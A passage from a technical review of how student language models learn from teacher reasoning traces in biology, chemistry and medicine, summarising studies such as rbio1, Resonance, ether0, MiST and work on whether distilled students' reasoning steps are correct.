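Istrate, Milletari and colleagues used no teacher traces in *rbio1*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on a simpler yes-or-no question, whether silencing one gene changes another. They scored its answers with a small neural network instead of the usual experimental results. The network was trained on results from three cell lines and predicted the outcomes in the fourth. If it gives a 0.8 probability that the gene changes, the student gets 0.8 points for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". The group calls this soft verification.

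| Model | Balanced accuracy | With a prompt to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 52.2% | |
| SUMMER | 79.9% | |
| rBio, rewarded by the predictive model | 85.5% | 88.9% |
| rBio, rewarded by experimental results | 88.3% | 90.7% |

Random guessing would score 50% because there are only two possible answers. Training with the predictive model brought the student to within three points of one trained on experimental results. This saves experiments on the new cell line, but the predictive model had learned from experiments on the other three. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Reasoning with cells*, which announced rBio, says that when rBio reasons step by step, it matches a version trained on experimental data. That holds if the experiment-trained version answers without the reasoning prompt (88.9% against 88.3%), but that version is 1.8 points ahead when both use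 the prompt.

rBio can't be ranked directly against SynthPert. SUMMER scores 0.80 in Istrate and colleagues' tests and about 0.59 in those of Phillips and colleagues, although both use PerturbQA. Phillips and colleagues calculated AUROC within groups of questions and then averaged, which probably removes the credit a model gets for knowing that some genes respond to almost anything. The costs differ too. Each rBio model trained for about ten days on eight GPUs, roughly 1,900 GPU-hours, compared with the 1.5 that Phillips and colleagues report for SynthPert.

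The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a wider shift in biology from supervised training to reinforcement learning. For example, the *OwkinZero* (2025) project built more than 300,000 checkable questions on drug discovery and used them to train models with 8 to 32 billion weights. These are questions with known answers, so their number can't be compared with counts of teacher traces.

### DNA, RNA and proteins: 1,000 to 20,000 traces

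Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, measured how the number of traces and training passes affects a student model in biology. They trained more than 100 models, mostly from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Each student receives numerical summaries of biological data from a separate model, such as one trained on genomes. The student must work out how a genetic variant leads to a disease in the DNA task, which of five genes is the best drug target in the RNA task, and what a protein does in the protein task. Each task has a familiar test set and an unfamiliar one, with molecular pathways, a disease or species absent from training.

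For DNA and RNA, the students trained on about 1,000 traces for between one and 32 passes. The 1.7B student's accuracy on familiar DNA questions rose from about 68% after one pass to 90% after 16. Its accuracy on unfamiliar ones peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell to 68% by 32. In the RNA task, accuracy on the unfamiliar disease fell by about 18 points from its peak. A project that tested only on familiar cases would therefore choose too many passes.

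For proteins, the group made a single pass and varied the number of traces. The scores are F-max, which combines precision and recall at the best confidence threshold.

| Student and test | 4,000 traces | 20,000 traces | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, familiar species | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.026 |
| 1.7B, unfamiliar species | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.047 |
| 4B, familiar species | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.022 |
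| 4B, unfamiliar species | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.026 |

Most of the gain came from the first 8,000 to 12,000 traces, after which the curves nearly flattened. As in MedVerse, larger sets also meant more training, with up to five times as many updates. However, extra passes through the same traces eventually lowered scores on unfamiliar species, while adding traces did not.

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised scores on the unfamiliar tests by about 5 points for DNA and up to 8 for proteins. When eight passes were split between the two stages, using one to three for fine-tuning and the rest for reinforcement learning generally gave the best results on unfamiliar cases. However, each pass of reinforcement learning took more computing than a pass of fine-tuning, so the schedules did not use equal amounts of computing. Fesser and colleagues scored only final answers, so a student could have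 reached them through shortcuts, as may have happened with many of PertReason's correct predictions.

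## Chemistry: reaction prediction and the effect of the student's starting knowledge

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (October 2026), Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues at Stanford had Kimi K3, a strong open model, explain 40,000 chemical reactions, then trained two students on the same explanations. Accuracy at predicting reaction products rose by 30 points for Qwen3-8B, from 2025, and by 53 points for Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026. The group calls the trained models Resonance.

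### Molecules as text

In forward reaction prediction, a model receives the starting molecules and has to name the main product. Chemists planning a synthesis use such predictions to check whether a proposed step is likely to work.

Language models read the molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, "=" marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. Hydrogen atoms are usually left out. Ethanol is CCO, and acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is CC(=O)O. They react to form ethyl acetate, a common solvent, written CCOC(C)=O.

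Ethyl acetate can also be written CC(=O)OCC. The scoring program therefore uses RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, to convert the model's answer and the recorded product to one standard form, and accepts the answer only if the two strings are identical. An answer with one misplaced atom, or with the mirror image of the right molecule, scores nothing, so guessing earns almost nothing, unlike on a multiple-choice exam.

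The reactions come from USPTO-50k, a set of about 50,000 reactions from United States patents, with 40,000 for training and 5,000 for testing.

### Resonance, stage by stage

| Stage | 8B student: examples | 8B student: accuracy | 27B student: examples | 27B student: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 1.2% | | 26.3% |
| Trained on Kimi K3's traces | 40,000 | 31.0% | 40,000 | 79.0% |
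| Trained on its own correct traces | 47,492 | 38.9% | 98,731 | 79.3% |
| Trained on pairs of its own traces | 28,747 pairs | 42.8% | 12,079 pairs | 79.6% |

Kimi K3, the teacher, saw each reaction together with its recorded product, so its traces are answer-visible. The prompt asked for 150 to 300 words under five headings, including the type of reaction, the bonds that break and form, and the mechanism. Aneesh and colleagues trained the student on all 40,000 traces without filtering, in three passes. One trace they print names the wrong nitrogen atom as the one that reacts, and that error stayed in the training data.

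The 8B student then wrote eight traces for each training reaction, 320,000 in all. About one in six reached the product listed in the patent records, and the group trained the student on these correct traces, except the longest. This stage did not use the teacher.

**Pairs.** The student next wrote 16 traces per reaction. Wherever it had produced both right and wrong answers, the group paired a correct trace with the wrong one whose product looked most like the right product. They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better text in a pair likelier relative to the worse one. Its main term for one pair is

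$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\bigr)$$

where $\Delta_w$ is the change in the log-probability of the correct trace since the stage began, $\Delta_l$ is the same for the wrong trace, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Both changes start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the correct trace has gained 5 and the wrong one has lost 5, the loss falls to 0.31.

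When the group skipped the middle stage and went straight to pairs, the 8B student reached 37.1% instead of 42.8%.

The last 3.9 points of the 8B student's score largely depend on the scoring rule. The scorer accepts the last answer anywhere in a response, even if the student never closed its reasoning block, which happened in 18.5% of the final student's responses. Under a stricter rule that reads only what follows the reasoning, the 8B student scores 26.2%, 34.5% and 34.9% after the three stages, so the gain from the pairs shrinks to 0.4 points. The trained 27B student's scores do not change under this rule. Aneesh and colleagues trained each model only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

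### Why the same traces gave different gains

With eight solved examples in its prompt, the untrained 8B model gave a properly formatted answer in 89% of the responses it finished, but its accuracy was only 2.0%. Unfamiliarity with the answer format therefore doesn't fully explain its failure. Over half of its valid answers copied the starting material.

The untrained 27B model could already do much of the task but often ran out of tokens. Only 41% of its responses finished reasoning within 16,384 tokens, and 54% of those were right. After training on Kimi K3's short traces, it answered within a few hundred tokens, so part of its 53-point gain came from finishing within the limit. If the untrained model's 54% accuracy held for all reactions, the gain in chemistry would be about 25 points. The true figure is likely to be higher, because the model probably finished the easier reactions more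 often.

Even so, the 27B student learned more chemistry from the traces. In heterocycle formation, where a reaction builds a ring containing an atom other than carbon, the 8B student solved at most one of the 103 test reactions at any stage, although its training data included 885 such reactions. The 27B student solved 43% of them after training on the teacher traces alone. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that the base model's original training, not the quality of the traces, limits the 8B student.

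The experiment can't isolate the effect of size, because the 27B base model is also a year newer and Alibaba trained it differently. The newer model's training data may also include more reactions from USPTO-50k, which has been public for years.

The stronger student gained more in chemistry, whereas in medicine the MedReason traces helped the weakest student most. Much of this difference may come from how much room the students had to improve. Unlike the strong medical students, the 27B chemistry model started well below its teacher and had ability that it wasn't turning into finished answers.

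The same comparison explains why self-training helped only the 8B student. Rejection sampling and preference pairs need reactions that a student gets right only some of the time. After the teacher stage, the group sampled eight answers for each training reaction.

| Result of eight attempts at a training reaction | 8B student | 27B student |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 0.3% | 65.5% |
| Some right | 51.5% | 31.7% |
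| None right | 48.2% | 2.8% |

The 27B student had little left to learn from its own attempts. The group weighted its data towards reactions the student solved in only some attempts and added the recorded product for the 1,108 it never solved, but the later stages raised its score by only 0.6 points, which is within sampling noise. The 8B student had no correct attempts to train on for nearly half of the reactions. It solved 52% of reactions at least once in eight attempts, but would have solved about 77% if its correct answers had been spread evenly, so its failures were concentrated in chemistry it couldn't do.

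### How the 27B student passed its teacher

Kimi K3 scored 57.4% on the test when it wasn't given the products, almost 22 points below the 27B student trained on its traces. Most of the difference arises because the USPTO-50k dataset records no solvents, catalysts or reaction conditions, and often omits the chemical that drives the reaction.

For example, a patent might describe reducing acetone to isopropanol with a reducing agent, but the test prompt would list only acetone and "No reagents". Kimi K3 usually predicts no reaction and returns the starting material, as it did in 413 of its 445 errors on reductions. A chemist who took the prompt literally might well give the same answer. The students had been trained on thousands of such records and had learned to always predict a reaction.

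The missing chemicals are concentrated in reductions, oxidations and deprotections (reactions that remove a temporary protective group). Of the 1,336 test prompts in these three classes, 1,207 list no reagent. The table separates the published scores for these three classes from those for the other classes.

| Model | Reductions, oxidations, deprotections | All other reactions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
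| Kimi K3, the teacher | 15% | 73% | 57.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9% | 83% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 83% | 78.7% |
| 8B student, all three stages | 52% | 39% | 42.8% |
| 27B student, teacher traces only | 72% | 82% | 79.0% |

About 70% of the 27B student's lead over Kimi K3 comes from these three classes. The student also leads by about nine points on the other classes, though Kimi K3 was running at its "low" reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one. The 8B student beats its teacher only where the reagents are missing, and scores little more than half as high as the teacher on everything else.

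As with SynthPert in biology, the student was trained on recorded outcomes and the teacher was tested without them, so the teacher's score is not an upper limit on the student's. The comparison with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra has the same limitation, since neither was trained on this dataset's conventions.

Aneesh and colleagues state that part of the 27B student's lead comes from the traces, not only from the recorded products. They didn't train a student on the products alone, so their experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. In PertReason, training on outcomes alone produced most of the gain. The Molecular Transformer, a specialist model from 2019, learned reaction prediction from pairs of reactants and products, with no reasoning text.

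### Sampling nine answers

To see whether self-training taught the 8B student new reactions, the group drew nine answers to every test question.

| 8B student | One answer | Majority vote over nine | At least one right in nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the teacher traces | 28.7% | 46.1% | 63.8% |
| After both self-training stages | 41.6% | 54.0% | 67.9% |

The single-answer scores differ slightly from the headline figures because they come from separate runs. Self-training raised single-answer accuracy by 12.9 points but raised the share of reactions the student could solve in nine attempts by only 4.1 points. It mostly made the student more consistent on reactions it could already solve. A majority vote over nine answers from the student trained only on teacher traces scored 46.1%, better than a single answer from the fully trained student. Voting needs no further training, but it takes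 nine times as much computing per answer.

### Telling the student that it is wrong

After training, the 8B student usually reasons in a single pass, like the traces it learned from. Before training, Qwen3-8B used phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every trace. Such phrases appear in only 11% of Kimi K3's traces and 13% of the trained student's. Kimi K3 may have written this way because it could see the answer or because the prompt asked for a short, structured account, and the group didn't separate the two causes.

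Asking the student to think longer, consider alternatives, or commit to its first conclusion did not help. When asked to consider alternatives, the student used reconsidering phrases more than twice as often, but its accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

The group then told the student that each of its answers was incorrect, whether or not it was. For comparison, the group used a neutral request to review the answer. The student received its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it.

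| Share of the 8B student's answers | After teacher traces | After its own correct traces | After pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned, neutral review | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Right answers abandoned, told wrong | 31.0% | 21.5% | 32.3% |
| Right answers lost in a fresh attempt | 41.8% | 28.0% | 25.1% |
| Wrong answers corrected, told wrong | 6.3% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Wrong answers corrected in a fresh attempt | 17.2% | 17.7% | 17.4% |

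When told it was wrong, the student changed between 22% and 32% of its correct answers. Compared with the neutral review, this lowered overall accuracy by 3.7 points after the first stage and by 9.2 after the last. Preference training made the student more accurate but also much more likely to give up a correct answer when told it was wrong.

The abandonment figures need context because the student's answers are unstable even without criticism. After the first stage, a fresh attempt with no feedback lost 42% of the right answers, more than false criticism did. The last two rows are stronger evidence, because a fresh attempt fixed about 17% of wrong answers, while telling the student that its answer was wrong fixed only about 6%. Even a user whose criticism was always correct would therefore do better to clear the conversation and ask again. The group ran these tests only on the 8B student,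 so it is unknown whether the 27B student handles criticism better.

### ether0: a model taught by its own specialists

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a student with 24 billion weights that the research organisation FutureHouse built on Mistral-Small, an open model from Mistral. Most of ether0's skill comes from reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. Besides predicting reactions, the tasks include turning a chemical name into SMILES, proposing a molecule with a given formula, and changing a molecule to make it more soluble. There are 640,730 problems in the June 2025 preprint and 577,790 in the conference version published later that year.

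The project alternates between distillation and reinforcement learning.

1. DeepSeek-R1 writes traces for some of the problems. Mistral-Small shortens them, because long traces made reinforcement learning slow without improving accuracy. This gives 14,021 traces.
2. Mistral-Small trains on those traces, then splits into seven copies. Each copy becomes a specialist in one task or a group of related tasks through reinforcement learning.
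3. The group collects correct responses from throughout the specialists' training, drops those with garbled reasoning and keeps at most two per problem. This gives 186,010 sequences.
4. A single model trains on these sequences and the original 14,021 traces, in one pass.
5. That model goes through a final round of reinforcement learning on all the tasks together.

ether0 began with traces from a stronger model, but they could not have taught it much chemistry, because DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems on many tasks and the group deliberately kept its wrong answers. The traces gave the student a way of reasoning and an answer format, much as the wrong traces in s1 did. Accuracy was often very low after this stage and rose sharply once the specialists began training against the verifiers. The group then transferred that skill to one model by training it on the 186,010 sequences,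 with some loss on tasks such as editing solubility that the final round recovered.

These teachers were no larger than the student, and their knowledge came from repeated attempts at checkable problems. That costs far more computing than asking a strong model to explain the answers. The final round alone ran on 384 GPUs for four days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours, while all three training stages of the 8B Resonance student took about 147. (ether0 covers many more tasks, so it also learned more.)

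Reinforcement learning also made the specialists' reasoning traces worse. As accuracy rose, invented chemical names and stray characters from other alphabets began to appear in them. After the group filtered out Arabic text, the next model's traces contained Cyrillic. Removing the bad traces before step 4 raised test scores by a few points, although the number of sequences stayed nearly the same.

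Narayanan and colleagues found that ether0 learned to predict reaction products from fewer examples than the Molecular Transformer. ether0 reached 70% accuracy after 46,000 training reactions. The published Molecular Transformer, trained on nearly 480,000, reached 64.1%, and versions the group retrained on its own set of about 60,000 never passed 30%.

The comparison favors ether0. Mistral-Small had been pretrained on a large amount of text, surely including some chemistry, before it was trained on these reactions, while the retrained Molecular Transformer started from scratch. The published Molecular Transformer had been trained on patent reactions, and the group had filtered patent data out of its own set, so that model was tested on reactions from an unfamiliar source. ether0 needed few recorded reactions, which matters when experiments are expensive, but it needed many attempts at them.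 The published settings for the reaction specialist (1,501 steps, 96 problems per step and four attempts per problem) imply about 576,000 attempts.

The group also trained a second model on the same distillation data with the thoughts deleted, leaving only questions and correct answers. Resonance lacks this kind of control. The model trained with reasoning did better on most tasks. Reasoning helped markedly with proposing a molecule that has a given formula or given chemical groups, and more modestly with predicting reaction products and translating names. It showed no clear benefit for editing solubility or completing a partial SMILES string. The paper gives the scores only as a chart, but they suggest that training on correct answers alone can produce much of the gain on reaction prediction, the task that Resonance learned.

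### MiST: how much chemistry the student needs first

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a model already produces occasionally. If every attempt at a reaction is wrong in the same way, all the attempts earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *MiST* (Bran, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls this requirement latent solvability, meaning that the model already assigns the right answer a small but non-negligible probability.

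They propose a cheap test to run before any reinforcement learning. It measures whether a model finds real SMILES strings more plausible than damaged ones, made by randomly deleting about a fifth of the grammar characters (such as brackets). For 10,000 molecules, the test takes the average log-probability $r$ that the model gives to the tokens in each string, and computes

$$\text{SCS} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{real}} - \bar r_{\text{damaged}}}{\sigma_{\text{pool}}}$$

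where $\sigma_{\text{pool}}$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets. If real strings average −1.0, damaged ones −1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.4, this symbolic competence score is 1.5. A model that can't tell them apart scores 0.

Bran and colleagues raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B by continuing its original training on 2.9 billion tokens of mostly chemical text, then fine-tuning it on about a billion tokens of chemistry examples. Afterward, they trained it with reinforcement learning on separate tasks. The table shows accuracy when the prompt calls for reasoning. Reaction naming means choosing a reaction's type from ten options.

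| Qwen2.5-7B | Symbolic competence | Reaction prediction | Reaction naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.97 | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| After the chemical text | 1.67 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| After fine-tuning as well | 1.74 | 25.2% | 30.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on the task tested | about 1.7 | 29.8% | 63.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on reaction prediction only, no chemistry training | 1.03 | 0.0% | |

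Reinforcement learning gave the untrained model nothing on reaction prediction. A smaller untrained model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned under the same treatment to write valid molecules more often, but not the right ones. After the chemistry training, reinforcement learning added 4.6 points on reaction prediction and 33.8 on naming. (The abstract reports a rise in naming from 10.9% to 63.9%, but the first figure belongs to the 3B model and the second to the 7B.)

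Bran and colleagues conclude that a score above 1.5 is necessary for reinforcement learning to unlock reasoning. The table shows that it isn't sufficient for solving reactions. Training on the chemical text raised the 7B model's score to 1.67, but the model still got almost every reaction wrong. Nearly all the improvement in reaction prediction came with fine-tuning, which barely changed the score, a measure of familiarity with the notation. The reported correlation between the score and later success at reaction prediction is 0.64, based on variants of only two base models.

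The score also varies a lot among larger models, but it does not follow their size. Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.09, while the 24B Mistral-Small scores 2.32, the highest of the six larger base models the group tested. FutureHouse had chosen Mistral-Small for ether0. Its high score is consistent with an early FutureHouse experiment in which the model learned to propose syntheses through reinforcement learning with no traces beforehand, going from zero successes to regular ones. However, this is one case, and Bran and colleagues calculated the score afterwards.

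The MiST fine-tuning data included DeepSeek-R1 traces, but their contribution is impossible to isolate. The training data table lists about 36,000 reasoning examples and more than three million ordinary ones, while another passage describes about 600,000 R1 solutions for translating between chemical names and SMILES.

Resonance overcame the same obstacle with far fewer tokens. Kimi K3 wrote 26.5 million tokens, including its hidden reasoning, and the 8B student's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%, high enough for its own attempts to become useful training data. MiST used about 3.9 billion tokens, roughly 150 times as many, to bring a 7B student to 25.2%. The two projects used different base models and test reactions, and MiST's training also covered naming compounds and inorganic materials. Still, for a single narrow task, 40,000 explained examples seem to have replaced most of the general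 chemistry training.

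## What the student learns: better answers, new knowledge or an imitated style

Student models in medicine, biology and chemistry usually scored higher after training on a teacher's traces, but a test score doesn't show what changed in the model. The three main explanations each imply a different pattern in the results.

| Account | What training on traces does | What should follow if it is right |
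|---|---|---|
| Activation | Teaches the student to use knowledge it already has | Gains come on questions the base model could nearly answer, and traces from another field help too |
| New facts | Adds knowledge the base model lacked | The student answers questions the base model never got right, and recalls more facts |
| Format | Teaches a way of writing, such as long attempts that delay the answer | Traces with false steps still help, and majority voting helps more than before |

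A student model can, to some degree, learn to give better answers, gain new knowledge and imitate the teacher's style all at once. The mix affects how many traces a project needs, because each new fact has to appear somewhere in them.

### Checking the reasoning one step at a time

Most projects in the earlier sections scored only the final answers. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, call it an under-examined assumption that the traces a model writes are correct and make sense to its users. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, tested whether the traces are correct in medicine. (They are a different group from the one behind MedS3.)

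DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote solutions to MedQA training questions with its long thinking mode switched off. The researchers kept the solutions that reached the right answer and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-8B with LoRA. They don't report how many traces they used, but one per question would give at most 10,178, the size of the MedQA training set. The only trace count in the paper, 3,303, is for a separate experiment on school science questions, so the gain per trace can't be calculated for the main result.

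To check the reasoning, a program split one trace per test question into steps. Kimi K2.6, an older model from the same family as the chemistry teacher Kimi K3, then labeled each step correct, false or uncertain. It was given the question, the correct answer and only that step of the trace, and was told to ignore tone and confidence. The error rate excludes the uncertain steps, about 9% of the total.

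| 1,273 MedQA test questions | Base model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer correct | 72.9% | 76.3% | |
| Majority vote over 64 answers correct | 74.7% | 84.4% | |
| Steps judged false | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |

The student's answers improved while its reasoning got worse. The rise in the error rate partly reflects shorter traces. The base model wrote about 5.6 correct and 2.4 false steps per question, while the student wrote about 3.2 of each, which is 43% fewer correct steps and a third more false ones. Many of the false steps still pointed towards the right option, for example by overstating the link between a finding and a disease or wrongly ruling out an alternative. The student used cautious words such as "may" about as often as before, so readers could not tell from its wording that its reasoning had got worse.

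Keeping only traces with correct answers would not solve the problem of false reasoning steps. On the 784 questions that both the base model and the student answered correctly, the share of false steps still rose from 22.1% in the base model to 37.5% in the student. This matters for projects that use distilled models as teachers, as ReasonMed did with two of its three teachers.

### Other judges, students and teachers

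The error rates depend heavily on the judge. GLM-4-32B rated 9.7% of steps false before training and 17.3% after, while Hunyuan-A13B rated 18.2% and 26.0% false. Both left more than half of the steps unlabeled. If these uncertain steps are counted as correct, the increase shrinks to 1.6 points for GLM and almost nothing for Hunyuan, so these two judges add only weak evidence that training increased the share of false steps. Under the same rule, the increase measured by Kimi stays at about 18 points.

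Jiang and colleagues also used the first 500 questions to test whether something other than facts affected Kimi's judgments. When Kimi was not shown the correct answer, the error rate still rose, from 28.8% for the base model to 46.2% for the student. They then had the base model's numbered steps rewritten as prose and the student's prose rewritten as a numbered outline, and the error rates were 26.1% for the base model and 47.7% for the student.

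Their finding that steps proposing or weighing a possible diagnosis got much worse is less secure. The share of these steps judged false rose from 31.1% to 61.8% when the judge's prompt included the answer, but only from 33.2% to 43.3% when it didn't, and the smaller rise could be chance. A judge given the answer may mark a reasonable alternative diagnosis as false because it isn't the right one.

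A clinician then reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. After weighting the sample to match the full set, the group estimated that 27.4% of the base model's steps were false, 40.7% of the student's and 2.4% of the teacher's. If each model wrote 50 of the reviewed steps, the 13-point gap between the base model and the student could easily be due to chance. The review is therefore good evidence that the teacher's reasoning contains far fewer false steps, but only weak evidence that training made the student's reasoning worse.

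Results on other students are more informative. Each one answered 500 MedQA questions once before and once after training.

| Student | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after | False steps, before | False steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 76.6% | 31.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
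| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

Mistral-7B, by far the weakest base model, improved on both measures. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable student can imitate an expert's way of explaining without having the knowledge to get each claim right, while a weak one still gains basic competence from the traces. However, Kimi rated 14.9% of Mistral's steps as uncertain after training, up from 0.1% before. If all of those steps were false, Mistral's reasoning would not have improved.

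With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, again without thinking, the 8B student's majority-vote score rose by 4.1 points instead of 9.7, and 41.1% of its steps were false instead of 50.3%. The better teacher improved the student's answers more but also made its reasoning worse, perhaps because the teacher's explanations contain more specific claims, which the student imitates without knowing the facts behind them.

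The pattern is weaker outside medicine. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, a student trained on the 3,303 traces answered 94.6% of questions correctly, up from 92.6%, while its share of false steps barely changed (9.2% to 8.6%). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of false steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3% with no real gain in correct answers. On that set, however, the teacher's own steps were false more often than the base model's.

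### Where the extra right answers came from

To find out how worse reasoning could accompany better answers, Jiang and colleagues took the base model's 64 answers to each question and ranked the correct option by how often the model had chosen it. They then checked how the student's vote changed.

| Correct option's rank in the base model's 64 answers | Questions | Change in its share of the vote, in points | Rescued (wrong to right) | Lost (right to wrong) |
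|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 951 | −2.2 | | 40 |
| Second | 196 | +28.0 | 123 | |
| Third | 56 | +20.2 | 21 | |
| Fourth | 22 | +27.5 | 8 | |
| Never chosen | 48 | +18.5 | 7 | |

If the base model chose a wrong option 35 times and the right one 20 times, a gain of 28 points would give the right option about 18 more votes, enough to win with 38. Of the 159 questions the model got right only after training, the right option had previously come second in 123.

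This supports the activation account. The base model's vote was wrong on 322 questions, and on 61% of those the runner-up was the right answer. A random pick from the three remaining options would have been right a third of the time. The base model evidently had a good deal of relevant knowledge even on questions it got wrong.

The bottom row shows little sign that the student learned new facts. On the 48 questions the base model never answered correctly, the student was right 18.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

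The method itself produces some of this pattern, because retraining can only turn the base model's wrong answers right or its right answers wrong, and close votes are the easiest to flip in either direction. The evidence of real improvement is that training corrected the answers to 159 questions and made only 40 wrong.

The same student was also tested on two other sets of medical questions without further training. On five-option Medbullets, it corrected 22 of the 47 questions where the right option had been the base model's second choice, but only four of the 78 where the base model had never chosen it. On MedMCQA, it corrected 222 of 700 and four of 287, respectively.

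Even so, the student, which had trained only on MedQA's patient cases, did not improve in single-answer accuracy on MedMCQA's recall questions (59.6% before, 59.4% after), so it probably lost about as many correct answers as it gained. The share of false steps in its reasoning on these questions rose from 32.2% to 49.5%.

Self-training had a similar effect on the 8B Resonance student in chemistry, which became more consistent without solving many new reactions.

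### Recall questions and reasoning questions

If traces mainly teach facts, gains should be largest on recall questions. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,609 questions from eleven medical and scientific tests into those that need a single recalled fact and those that need several steps of inference.

A small classifier trained on MedXpertQA, which labels whether each question tests reasoning, agreed with the labels on 81 of 100 held-out questions. Medically trained annotators did about as well (79). The classifier labeled only 32.8% of all the questions as reasoning, including 65% of MedQA and 9% of MedMCQA. The division is rough, and "reasoning" here mostly means that the question describes a long patient case. Question length alone predicts the label 72% of the time, and the classifier put only 15 of 390 GPQA questions in the reasoning group, despite their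 difficulty.

Thapa and colleagues then retrained Llama-3.1-8B on the m1, HuatuoGPT-o1 and MedReason sets, after removing known overlaps with the tests. For comparison, they trained it on the same questions and answers without the traces.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall questions | Reasoning questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 48.4% | 36.0% | 44.4% |
| Untrained, prompted to reason step by step | 56.9% | 40.7% | 51.6% |
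| HuatuoGPT-o1 set, without traces | 55.1% | 41.7% | 50.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 set, with traces | 56.6% | 42.1% | 51.9% |
| MedReason set, without traces | 55.1% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| MedReason set, with traces | 54.9% | 41.2% | 50.4% |
| m1 set, without traces | 52.5% | 38.3% | 47.8% |
| m1 set, with traces | 60.5% | 47.1% | 56.1% |

Prompting the untrained model to reason step by step raised its score by 7.2 points, more than half of the best trained student's gain of 11.7. Only the m1 traces clearly beat prompting, by 3.6 points on recall questions and 6.4 on reasoning questions. These results fit the activation account better than the new-facts account.

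The m1 traces also beat training without traces by 8.3 points, while the HuatuoGPT-o1 and MedReason traces made almost no difference (+1.2 and −1.2). Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. The m1 traces came from a different teacher and are much longer than the other two sets' traces, so either difference could explain the larger gain.

To test recall more directly, the group added 7,627 difficult questions with DeepSeek-R1 traces to the m1 set. When these were recall questions, the student's recall score barely changed (60.5% to 60.1%). When they were reasoning questions, its reasoning score rose from 47.1% to 49.1%, a gain small enough to be chance. The recall traces may still have taught the student medical facts that the test didn't cover, since a trace about one disease rarely contains the fact needed to answer a question about another.

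By contrast, reinforcement learning on the 7,627 reasoning questions raised the recall score to 63.6%. Since this stage used no teacher text, the student probably got better at using what it had already learned.

### Supplying the missing facts

Li and colleagues separated knowledge from reasoning in scientific problem-solving by controlling which facts a model received. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 462,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces for mathematics problems, 512,000 for science questions, or both. The mathematics traces teach long reasoning but should contain little biology or chemistry.

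They also had DeepSeek-R1 extract "knowledge ingredients" from its own traces. Each states a general fact that makes sense without the question, and the group checked that the statements did not give away the answer. They put these facts in the prompt of a model answering the same question. The table shows results on GPQA and on LabBench, a multiple-choice test of biology research skills.

| Model | Qwen, GPQA | Qwen, LabBench | Llama, GPQA | Llama, LabBench |
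|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.3% | 32.4% | 28.1% | 33.6% |
| Mathematics traces | 39.5% | 30.2% | 36.2% | 34.8% |
| Science traces | 41.6% | 31.8% | 39.0% | 36.0% |
| Both sets of traces | 40.8% | 33.8% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Untrained, with facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2% | 41.4% | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Both sets of traces, with facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 54.5% | 43.9% | 54.7% | 48.7% |

Untrained models given the right facts in the prompt beat the best trained models without those facts by 4 to 8 points, even though the training had used close to a million traces. This fits Huang and colleagues' view that missing facts limited m1. The trained models also gained from having the facts in the prompt and stayed ahead of untrained models given the same facts, so training on the traces had improved their use of facts.

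But the list also shows the model which facts matter, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote its traces while solving each question. Choosing those facts is part of answering the question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have stored a fact but fail to retrieve it, and they tested this on the students trained only on mathematics.

The researchers tested the students and the untrained models with questions about facts from those students' science answers. On facts from GPQA answers, Qwen scored 72.3% before training and 73.0% after, while Llama scored 70.9% before and 68.9% after. The mathematics traces had added no measurable science knowledge. But the untrained Qwen scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro when given facts that the mathematics student had written down, compared with 59.0% when given facts from its own traces. The student had become better at recalling useful facts that the base model already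 had.

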